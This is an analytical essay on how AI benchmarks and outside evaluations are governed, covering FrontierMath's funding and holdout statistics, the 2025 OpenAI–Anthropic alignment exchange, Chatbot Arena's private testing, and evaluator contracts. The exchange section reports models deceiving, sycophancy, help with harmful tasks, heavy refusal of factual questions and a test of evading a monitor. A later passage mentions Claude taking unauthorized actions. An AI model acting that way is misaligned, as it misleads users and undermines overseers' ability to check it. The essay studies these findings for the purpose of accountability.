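Besiroglu called the 50-problem holdout set "unseen-by-OpenAI", which suggests that the company had none of it. Epoch's fuller description is more exact, saying that OpenAI would also own these problems and would receive their statements but not their solutions. Later figures agree with this. In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch reports that OpenAI has the statements of all 290 private problems in the original set (Epoch had made the other ten public) and the solutions to 237. The remaining 53 solutions are withheld, three more than Epoch had planned.

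Epoch was also still finalising the holdout set in January 2025, after OpenAI had announced its score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed the score but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set.

### Who knew

Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November launch and received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model and a FrontierMath score of 25.2%. On the same day Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, without mentioning that OpenAI owned the problems or could read the solutions.

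The mathematicians were in a worse position than the public, because they had supplied the problems. According to a LessWrong post summarised by The Decoder, they had signed non-disclosure agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch would use them. An Epoch contractor wrote the post, Meyer (2025) reports in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. The post started a public dispute over what had been a footnote.

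Besiroglu apologised. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for the freedom to tell its contributors. The contract explains why Epoch could not name OpenAI, but Epoch concedes that it was free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. It told only some of them, leaving many unaware, and accepts that its communication should have been more systematic. A mathematician who would gladly write problems for an independent institute might refuse to write them for a developer, or ask for a higher fee.

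### The promise not to train

OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was oral. When Meyer's article appeared on 21 January 2025, the company had not answered a question from *Fortune* about its use of the problems. However, Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that the company "did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3". (o1 was o3's predecessor.) Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, wanted OpenAI to disclose the whole business arrangement, including whether it had trained on the material indirectly.

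McAleese's statement is broader than the promise Besiroglu described because it covers validation as well as training. In validation, a developer runs many versions of a model on the test questions and keeps the one that scores best, which a ban on training does not prevent. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a LessWrong post, calls FrontierMath a golden opportunity for this. A reader replied that OpenAI could just as well set aside some of its own training problems. That is a reasonable objection, since a company with OpenAI's resources can commission other problems. But hard problems with checked answers are scarce, and OpenAI could run these whenever it liked, while its competitors had to wait for Epoch to test them. McAleese's denial applies only to o1 and o3, not to later models.

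### What 50 held-out problems can show

If a developer has trained on the shared solutions, its model should do worse on the problems whose solutions it never had. The difficulty is that scores on a small set also vary by luck. Suppose a model solves 25% of the 250 shared problems. The standard error, which measures how far a score is likely to stray by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score p on n problems. For the shared problems, this is

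√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points.

For an uncontaminated model, which should also score about 25% on the 50 held-out problems, it is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.061, or 6.1 points.

The two scores vary independently, so the standard error of the difference between them comes from adding the squares:

√(0.027² + 0.061²) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 points.

By convention, researchers treat a difference as real when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces one that large only about one time in twenty. Here that threshold is about 13 points (1.96 × 6.7). Epoch could reasonably say something was wrong only if the model solved about 6 of the 50 held-out problems, instead of the 12 or 13 expected from an honest score.

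Smaller amounts of cheating would usually go undetected. If contamination had raised a model's score from 15% to 25%, the holdout would fail to reveal the 10-point gap more often than not. Even a true gap of 13 points would be detected only about half the time, since chance is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. An 80% chance of detection requires a true gap of about 17 points, as when a model that scores 25% has a real ability of about 8%.

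Enlarging the holdout to 150 of the 300 problems would have lowered the threshold only to about 10 points. To detect a 5-point gap at this score, Epoch would need about 1,150 problems, divided equally between the holdout and the rest.

The calculation also assumes that the held-out problems are as hard as the others and that the developer cannot work out the missing solutions. OpenAI had the problem statements, so it could have paid mathematicians to solve them, but that would have been deliberate cheating. If the shared files reached the training data by accident, withholding the solutions would still prevent most of the damage to the test, since a model learns little from a problem without its answer.

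Epoch's figures for GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model, show that a holdout of this size may be too small to establish whether contamination raised a score. The model solved 52% of the shared problems and 42% of the held-out ones. Epoch reports that the difference is not statistically significant, and the same arithmetic gives a threshold of about 15 points. But a gap of 10 points, give or take 15, is compatible both with no contamination and with contamination that raised the score by 20 points.

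### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*, Epoch released the results of its own test of o3 on 18 April 2025, just after OpenAI put the model on sale, and o3 scored around 10%. The 15-point fall is about four standard errors on sets of this size, too large to be plausibly explained by luck. Readers who already distrusted OpenAI could easily blame contamination, but the two tests differed in several other ways.

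To begin with, they used different models. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the o3 it released was not the model it had shown in December. The released version had less computing power available while answering, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. Wenda Zhou, of OpenAI's technical staff, said in Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* that the company had made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general.

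The tests differed too. Epoch says in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it took no part in OpenAI's run, and that OpenAI may have used more computing power or a stronger scaffold (the software that lets a model run code and organise its work). OpenAI also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

OpenAI's December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. An Epoch comment in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes two scores for o3, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. Epoch did not know what had produced the higher score, but was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model. The fair criticism of OpenAI is therefore that it promoted a result its customers could not reproduce. This criticism concerns how OpenAI reported its results, and applies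 whether or not anyone there had looked at the answers.

A contamination test has to keep the model and settings fixed and change only whether the developer has seen the solutions. Epoch's comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro does this, because both scores come from the same model under the same conditions.

### Tier 4

OpenAI then commissioned harder problems, and Epoch renamed the original set Tiers 1–3. The new Tier 4 has 50 research-level problems, two of them public. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has the statements and solutions for 28 of the other 48, and Epoch withholds both for the remaining 20. This holdout arrangement is better than the one for the original set, though it covers fewer problems.

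Testing still exposes the questions to whoever runs the model. Epoch's own software ran into timeouts with GPT-5.2 Pro, so Epoch tested the model by hand on the ChatGPT website, which sent the held-out questions through OpenAI's computers. DeepSeek-V3.2 is an open-weight model, so Epoch could avoid sending the questions to its developer. For data security, it ran the model on the servers of another company, Fireworks.

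Epoch has published the split for three OpenAI models, including GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model | Solved of the 28 shared problems | Solved of the 20 held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (at least once in two runs) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

Every model did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch wrote of GPT-5.2 Pro that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", which is correct. But contamination would push the scores the other way, so something else must account for the pattern. It may be luck, and the three rows are not independent, since each new model tends to solve what the last one solved. For GPT-5.2 Pro alone, however, Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, puts the chance of so large a difference at about 3%. (For GPT-5.4 Pro it is about 7%, in line with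 Epoch's view that the difference is not significant.)

If the held-out problems are easier than the others, the comparison could hide contamination. A contaminated model might score the same on both sets, whereas an uncontaminated one should do better on the held-out problems. An evaluator can guard against this by drawing the holdout at random from the finished set, and a contract can require it.

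A developer can pay for testing without gaining ownership or requiring secrecy. In July 2025, xAI paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement, kept editorial control, and published a Tier 4 score of 2%.

OpenAI's ownership became awkward again in September 2026, when it launched GPT-6 Astra with a table of Tier 4 scores that included a competitor's model. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the page to track how the scores changed. The score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 started at 87.8%, fell to 78% within three hours, and was 83% the next day. The score for OpenAI's older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 83% to 80.5% and back, while Astra's stayed at 97.6%.

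OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact checkpoint, scaffold and run. That is plausible for a set this small. These percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 41, the number of private Tier 4 problems by then, so Fable 5.1 went from 36 correct answers to 32 and then 34. The standard error at that level is about six points. Forlini adds that companies usually take competitors' scores from published leaderboards rather than running the tests themselves. Even so, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on OpenAI's page grew from about 10 points to almost 20 during the first afternoon, and was about 15 the next day.

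Astra's own score is harder to explain by contamination. It corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems, so Astra must have solved all but at most one of the problems OpenAI had never received.

### Errors in the answer key

While testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems. Its grading program had marked correct answers from five model versions as wrong on one problem, and the other had a faulty problem statement. Epoch rescored the models and repaired one of the public sample problems. Several models had answered that problem correctly as written, but their answers didn't match the key.

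In May 2026, Epoch AI disclosed in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After checking by hand, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, documented in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
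| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed broadly similar. The earlier scores had therefore ranked the models fairly well but understated what they could do. Anyone who used those scores to judge how close AI was to research mathematics had been underestimating its ability for up to nineteen months.

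Secrecy may have delayed the discovery, and it certainly reduced the number of people who could have noticed the errors. Epoch could not show the problems to other parties without OpenAI's written permission, which limited mathematicians' ability to check problems they had not written. OpenAI had most of the statements and solutions, and its researchers were well placed to find mistakes while testing their own models, but Epoch's account of the agreement mentions no duty to report them.

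Yet publication would not have guaranteed a quick correction. The faulty sample problem had been public since February 2025, but Epoch fixed it only eleven months later. Checking research-level mathematics is slow and expensive, and few people do it unpaid. The large review also relied on AI assistance, and models good enough to find errors in an expert's answer had only recently appeared. Secrecy probably caused some of the delay, but the shortage of capable checkers seems to have caused more.

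A model that returns the wrong answer from an old key was very likely exposed to that key, because independent reasoning would rarely produce the same mistake. Epoch could look for such matches among the shared problems and use the held-out ones for comparison. A few exact matches might be stronger evidence of exposure than a 10-point gap in scores.

Epoch has since built a test with no answer key for a developer to own or leak. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Models submit proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. Translating the problems into Lean can still introduce errors. Epoch took 50 translations from a Google project, had AI produce the other 18, and warns that mistakes may remain.

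Contamination returns once a solution is public. Epoch AI therefore lists every solution and links to any of its own models' proofs and transcripts that it has published. It also compares the solutions' dates with each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. As of 29 October 2026, every model it had tested had a cutoff earlier than the first of the 17 solutions.

### The missing clauses

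Most of the dispute concerned matters that a few sentences in the original contract could have settled.

| Part of the dispute | Clause that would have prevented it | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors did not know who would receive their work | Epoch tells each contributor, before work starts, who is paying and what the payer will see | Some may refuse to take part |
| The public learned of the funding on the day of the o3 launch | Epoch may name the funder and describe its access from the day it announces the benchmark | Readers may still distrust a test that a developer paid for |
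| Nobody outside could tell what OpenAI had promised | A written ban on training and validation, covering every future model | Outsiders cannot see whether the developer complies |
| Epoch could not vouch for the 25.2% | OpenAI publicises no score until Epoch has tested the same version on a finished, randomly drawn holdout | Gaps below about 13 points |
| Two o3 scores seemed to contradict each other | Every published score names the model version, computing budget, scaffold and problem set | Some variation between runs |
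| Errors stayed in the answer key | Both sides report suspected errors, and Epoch may show problems to outside reviewers under a duty of secrecy | Errors that no reviewer catches |

The disclosure clauses would have required the least sacrifice from OpenAI. It eventually gave permission, so it gained only a few weeks of silence, and that silence did more damage to the benchmark's reputation than the funding did. A written ban on using the benchmark for training would have been useful even though Epoch could not inspect OpenAI's training data. If an employee later revealed a breach, Epoch could cite the contract's wording, whereas the parties to an oral promise can disagree about what it covered.

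The clause on publicity would have been harder to get. It would have made OpenAI delay its o3 score by months or drop it from the launch, and a company paying for a benchmark may well refuse. Epoch would then have had to give up either the funding or the clause. Epoch has since promised to proactively disclose sponsorship and data access, and to inform contributors before they take part. That binds only Epoch, so if the next funder asks for secrecy, Epoch will have to turn down the contract to keep its promise.

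## When competitors share a test: the OpenAI and Anthropic exchange and Chatbot Arena

In the FrontierMath dispute, one developer owned a test that its competitors also took. Competitors have shared other tests under different arrangements. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and each published its findings. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by its users' votes, dozens of developers compete under rules set by a separate operator. A few of them obtained far more private testing and user data than the rest.

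### The OpenAI and Anthropic exchange

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exchange. OpenAI (2025) describes the other half in a post published the same day.

| | Anthropic testing OpenAI | OpenAI testing Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
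| Access | Public API; no weights | Public API; no weights |
| Safety filters outside the model | Some relaxed for the tests | Some relaxed for the tests |
| The model's private reasoning | Not available | Readable, at least in part |
| Publication | Own report, 27 August 2025 | Own report, 27 August 2025 |

The difference in the fourth row affected what each side could learn. Anthropic had to leave out tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI published passages of Claude's reasoning. OpenAI noticed that o3's reasoning was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4's often avoided the language of deception even as the model deceived, a comparison Anthropic could not have made. The gap presumably came from what each company's API ordinarily shows customers, so an agreement that promises both sides "API access" may give them unequal access.

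The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the chance of major misunderstandings about how to use each other's models. The purpose was accuracy, although a confidentiality review would happen at the same stage. The exchange did not prevent either company from publishing unflattering findings about the other.

Anthropic had a version of Claude play the user in simulated conversations and a Claude model score the results. Anthropic found o3 about as well behaved as its own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful tasks, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, and a direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

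OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions above a user's. They were weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. On factual questions without web access, they refused to answer as much as 70% of the time, which kept their errors low but made them less useful.

Neither company claimed to have ranked the models precisely, because each had built its tests around its own models. Anthropic's software gave models instructions for using tools in a plain-text format that the company had optimised for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. In one test, a model had to carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring model detecting it. Claude succeeded more often, which would make it the greater risk, but Bowman and colleagues attribute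 most of the difference to Anthropic's software, which did not keep a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. OpenAI's testers had written many of their prompts to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so they could easily have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude.

The two companies also had less at stake than in a pre-release test. All the models were already on sale, so a bad result could not delay a launch. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared, and in its post it answers several of Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to improvements in the new model. The exchange is good evidence that competitors can publish criticism of each other's current products, but little evidence about whether they would accept the same terms a week before a release.

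Bowman and colleagues expect such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because coordination takes a lot of work and each side has to test models it doesn't know well. They think releasing test materials openly is more practical. Open release removes the need to negotiate, but it also means the questions could end up in any developer's training data.

### Anthropic's withdrawal of OpenAI's access

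On 1 August 2025, after the tests but before the reports, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude through its API. It said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) quotes the terms that Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking, which forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, to train competing models without approval, or to reverse engineer the service.

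OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety was standard in the industry. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* adds that OpenAI called the decision disappointing and pointed out that it had not restricted Anthropic's access in return.

Anthropic said it would still allow access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". Crouse reports that this exception covered OpenAI specifically, but according to The Decoder, Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify.

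Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* found the joint exercise intriguing because the ban had come earlier the same month. The two were compatible, since Anthropic objected to what it saw as product development and the joint tests were over when the ban came. But the exception is difficult to apply. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's disputed tests covered coding and creative writing as well as prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. A safety evaluator would send many of the same prompts. The results can show whether Claude is safe and also where OpenAI's next model needs to improve to beat Claude.

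A contract between competitors therefore has to cover what happens to the results as well as what the tester may send. It could name the staff who may see the transcripts and bar them from sharing them with anyone who trains or tunes a competing model. Competitors would still learn something from a published summary, but they would all learn it at the same time.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

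A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a question, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site calls this a battle. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength π_i and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, provided a chain of comparisons with other models links them. It assumes that each score is an unbiased estimate of a model's strength. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that private testing broke this assumption. They analysed about two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

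Some developers could enter several unreleased variants of a model under codenames, see how each scored, and release only the best. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 such variants before releasing Llama 4, and Google had tested 10. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. The researchers found none from academic laboratories.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the variants are identical, because each score is partly luck. If a developer tests N variants and β̂_k is the measured score of variant k, then for N of at least two

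E[max(β̂_1, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k].

To demonstrate this on the real site, the researchers entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice without telling the operator. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The gap is small, since a 17-point lead on Arena's scale means winning about 52% of battles. Chance alone would often produce a gap this size, because each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 if these are the usual 95% intervals.

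Based on the same figures, a developer that entered 27 identical models could expect its best score to be roughly 22 points too high, because the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard errors above the mean. Real variants also differ in quality, which increases the spread. Two versions of a larger model from the researchers' own company scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

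The paper's simulation is less useful for estimating the size of the effect. The paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. The simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ in quality, which outsiders don't know for Meta or Google.

The operator, LMArena (since renamed Arena), rejected the charge that it let developers report their luckiest score. It said it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* adds that any selection bias disappears quickly as users cast new votes on the released model.

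That answer addresses luck, since new votes will pull a lucky score back towards the model's true strength, but it doesn't address selection for quality. If voters really do prefer one variant to the other 26, its advantage will last, and a developer that could enter only one variant had no chance to find its own best. Arena can fairly reply that customers benefit when developers release the better version. On its page about codenamed models, Arena says that companies already compare many versions in private and that it lets the public take part.

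This defence holds only if customers receive the version that earned the score, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that they do. In April 2025, Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry turned out to be an experimental version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. Arena's operator said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and that it would add the public version and release more than 2,000 battle results for inspection, in a statement reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog (Willison (2025)).

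Willison also thought that the operator's reply to Singh and colleagues missed the main point. When a developer can enter dozens of models and publish only one score, the public loses information about how reliably that developer builds good models. Likewise, if a safety evaluator examines ten checkpoints but may report only on the one released, readers can't tell whether the other nine were just as safe.

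### Who receives the users' questions

Battles also give developers data. A developer that serves its model through its own API receives every prompt users send to the model, so it collects more prompts when it enters more variants or its models appear more often. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A developer whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data from its battles.

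"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. A single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. The operator had also almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, but officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models were somewhat more likely than closed ones to be dropped this way. The data shares are based on counts of battles, and each battle sends the same question to two models, so two companies may hold the same question.

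Old questions are useful because users ask some of them again. In the data Singh and colleagues received for their own models, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. To measure the benefit, they trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in the share of training examples taken from Arena. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions chosen from Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge.

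| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The models became better at answering Arena's kind of question, and their win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, but their general knowledge did not improve.

The operator disputes the 112% figure, which does not measure a gain on the leaderboard. An AI judge chose the winners, the questions were a fixed set, and the researchers had only a small model to improve. A leading developer with plenty of its own conversation data would probably gain less. The experiment also doesn't show that any developer trained on Arena's questions, although Singh and colleagues think it likely. They disclose that many of them work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and that they began the study after noticing that one of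 Cohere's models appeared less often than closed ones. Their experiment with identical models is still convincing because it depends only on scores that Arena itself produced.

ARC Prize limits this exposure by adding a public practice set to the semi-private and private sets of ARC-AGI puzzles. It can't check whether a provider keeps the semi-private puzzles, but if a model did much better on them than on private ones of equal difficulty, ARC Prize would have reason to suspect a leak. Arena has no comparable set of held-back questions, because users write its questions during the test and these go straight to the developers.

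### Arena's rules in 2026

The operator has adopted some of the study's recommendations. The table compares four of them with what the operator promised in 2025 and with its published policy, last updated on 30 April 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's position |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Promised to mark a released model's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes, if more than 10 models were in private testing at once |
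| Set a public limit, such as three variants at a time | Every provider may test several variants, within the system's constraints |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Usually equal exposure, with more for new and leading models |
| List every model removed | Public list of models retired since June 2025 |

The sampling rule has changed the most. LMArena previously showed higher-scoring models more often, which gave the leaders more data. Arena says it now typically shows models equally often, but the exception for leading models preserves some of their advantage. Arena also adjusts its calculations so that unequal exposure does not bias the scores. This makes the ranking fairer but does not affect the questions that developers collect.

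Developers still receive conversation data from the private tests. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* set the sample at up to 20% of the votes, and the 2026 version gives the purpose as helping providers improve their models. Arena therefore both evaluates models and supplies data for improving them. This is defensible if every developer can get the data on the same terms and readers know about the arrangement. Even on the same terms, however, a company testing twenty variants will receive more data than a university testing one.

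### Why developers restrict testing

Release dates leave evaluators short of time. Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI's Latest Threats Make a Mockery of Its Claims to Openness* pointed out that in 2024 METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the autonomous abilities of OpenAI's o1-preview in the time it had access. The following year, ZDNet reported in a headline that OpenAI's testing had gone from months to days, and the *Financial Times* and TechCrunch ran similar stories. Architecture and Governance's *The Trials and Tribulations of an AI Arms Race*, an opinion piece that cites all three, blames competition. OpenAI has long since replaced the models described in those reports.

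The evidence from 2026 is more about how tests are prepared than how long they last. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports on cyber evaluations that ran with internet access, including one that the security firm Irregular carried out on OpenAI models. According to an unnamed source, the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run. The source did not blame a deadline, but companies can easily cut these discussions short when a release is near.

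Safety precautions can also reduce outside access. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models after three incidents it disclosed in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). A contract that promises an evaluator a fixed number of days should therefore specify whether days lost to a safety pause count toward the total.

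Developers also worry about leaks. News that a strong model is nearly ready helps competitors plan their own launches, and news of a weak one helps them sell against it. This gives developers one reason to want codenames on Arena, and it helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models.

Evaluators need developers to keep working with them. Arena attracts visitors partly by offering models unavailable elsewhere, which only developers can supply. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of the site's problems came from a series of concessions to large providers. If Arena alone insisted on publishing every variant's score, developers could take their previews to a site with looser rules. Medical editors avoided this problem by adopting their rule on sponsored trials together, which left drug companies with fewer prestigious alternatives.

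### A two-developer example

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between open publication, which lets evaluators publish everything except agreed secrets, and restriction, which lets the developer hold back bad results. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B accepts open publication | B restricts |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts open publication | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
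| A restricts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If only one developer restricts, it gets 4 and the open developer gets 1, because customers see only the open developer's faults. If both restrict, neither gains an advantage and customers trust both less, so each gets 2.

A does better by restricting in either case, getting 4 instead of 3 if B is open and 2 instead of 1 if B restricts. The same is true for B, so both restrict and get 2 each, when both could have had 3 by being open. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even when both developers are honest, and an evaluator that asks only one of them to be more open is asking it to accept a loss.

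A common rule can change the outcome by making restriction costly. Let p be the penalty, which might be a fine, or exclusion from a leaderboard that customers consult. Restricting alone now pays 4 − p, and restricting together pays 2 − p. Open publication becomes the better choice in both cases when

3 > 4 − p and 1 > 2 − p,

that is, when p is greater than 1. The penalty has to outweigh the advantage of hiding bad results, but it need not be ruinous. It does have to apply to both developers, and someone has to be able to detect a breach.

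Repeated dealings can have the same effect without a regulator. Suppose the developers expect to meet in many tests, and each will restrict permanently if the other does so once. Restricting gains 1 point now (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If each round is worth δ times the one before, restriction doesn't pay when

δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ ½.

The OpenAI and Anthropic exchange met some of the conditions for this kind of cooperation, because each company could see what the other published and respond in a later test. On Chatbot Arena, developers could not fully see each other's results, because some scores were unpublished and a developer could not tell how many its competitors had withheld.

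Under the original payoffs, neither developer would open up first, because doing so alone lowers its payoff from 2 to 1. But in September 2026 Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI promised to match it, so competition raised the promised terms.

The example allows for this if openness itself wins customers or political goodwill. Let r be the reputation that the more open developer gains at the other's expense. Opening up alone is then worth 1 + r, and restricting alone is worth 4 − r. Moving first is worthwhile if 1 + r > 2, and matching is worthwhile if 3 > 4 − r. Both hold when r > 1, the same threshold as for the penalty. An r that large is plausible for that September, because both companies had recently paused some work over safety concerns and had unusually good reasons to show that outsiders could check their work.

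The pledges are weaker evidence than signed terms would be. A company gains reputation on the day it announces a pledge, but keeping the pledge hurts it most later, when an evaluator wants to publish something damaging shortly before a launch. By then the public may have stopped paying attention, and r may have fallen below 1.

Senior figures at the leading developers have asked for rules that would bind their competitors. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes two proposals from July. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to test models before release. These reviews would be voluntary but might later become binding. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing. Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,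 called for shared safety thresholds that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

Based on the example, we would expect these requests from developers that would accept openness if their competitors had to accept it too. Another, less generous explanation is that large companies can afford compliance costs that might keep smaller ones out of the market. A rule on publication would be less open to that suspicion than most rules, because letting an evaluator publish its findings costs a small developer little.

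## Contracts between developers and private evaluators

Without a common rule on publication, each private evaluator has to negotiate its own contract, and outsiders seldom see the terms. OpenAI's post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is an exception, with an appendix that includes three excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers.

OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and their wording suggests they come from more than one agreement. In two, the evaluator is the "Supplier", and one of these also refers to "Services", as in a purchase contract. The third refers to a "Researcher" and allows more freedom to publish. Reading the three as a single contract would be a mistake, because an evaluator may have signed one version without seeing another.

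### OpenAI's published clauses

The first excerpt covers what the evaluator creates or discovers, which the contract calls "Supplier Work Product". The evaluator "retains" the right to use this work for research and academic publication, or OpenAI "licenses back" that right, "as applicable". The evaluator keeps the right if it owns the work, but needs OpenAI's licence to use its own findings if OpenAI owns the work. OpenAI left out the opening of the clause, so readers can't tell which arrangement is more usual.

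Either way, the right comes with conditions. The use must not be commercial, which could prevent a security firm from selling a longer version of its report, and it must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission. Before publishing anything, the evaluator must also submit it to OpenAI for "review and approval in writing".

The excerpt sets no grounds for refusing approval and no deadline for a reply. Facebook's contract with academics let researchers publish after 30 days, whereas under this wording OpenAI could block a report by not answering. In the post, OpenAI says the purpose of its review is to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. That purpose is much narrower than the clause, but an evaluator in a dispute would probably have to rely on the contract.

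Under the first excerpt, confidential information includes OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and any work product that the evaluator created or discovered by using them. The second excerpt is broader and covers all of the evaluator's work product, whichever model it came from, as well as the terms of the agreement. The evaluator must keep this information secret and may use it only to perform services for OpenAI. Boots relied on similar contract language to block Betty Dong's thyroid study.

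Because the second excerpt makes the terms confidential, an evaluator that signed it could not print the review clause in its report without permission. Information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator is exempt, so evaluators can presumably now quote at least the sentences that OpenAI printed in its post.

In the third excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends two years after the disclosure, except for trade secrets, which the evaluator must protect for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that is valuable because competitors lack it and whose owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. Details of a model's design could easily qualify for longer than two years. A score on a hacking test is harder to defend as a trade secret once the developer has withdrawn the model, but the excerpt does not specify who decides whether it still qualifies.

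Most findings would be of little use if held back for two years, because few people would still be using the model they describe. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do without human help, published its report on GPT-5 in August 2025 and its report on GPT-5.6 Sol less than eleven months later.

The third excerpt also lifts the duty of secrecy for some noncommercial research. The researcher may publish information that OpenAI has approved in writing, or information "resulting from" a version that OpenAI has made generally available.

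### One test at two dates

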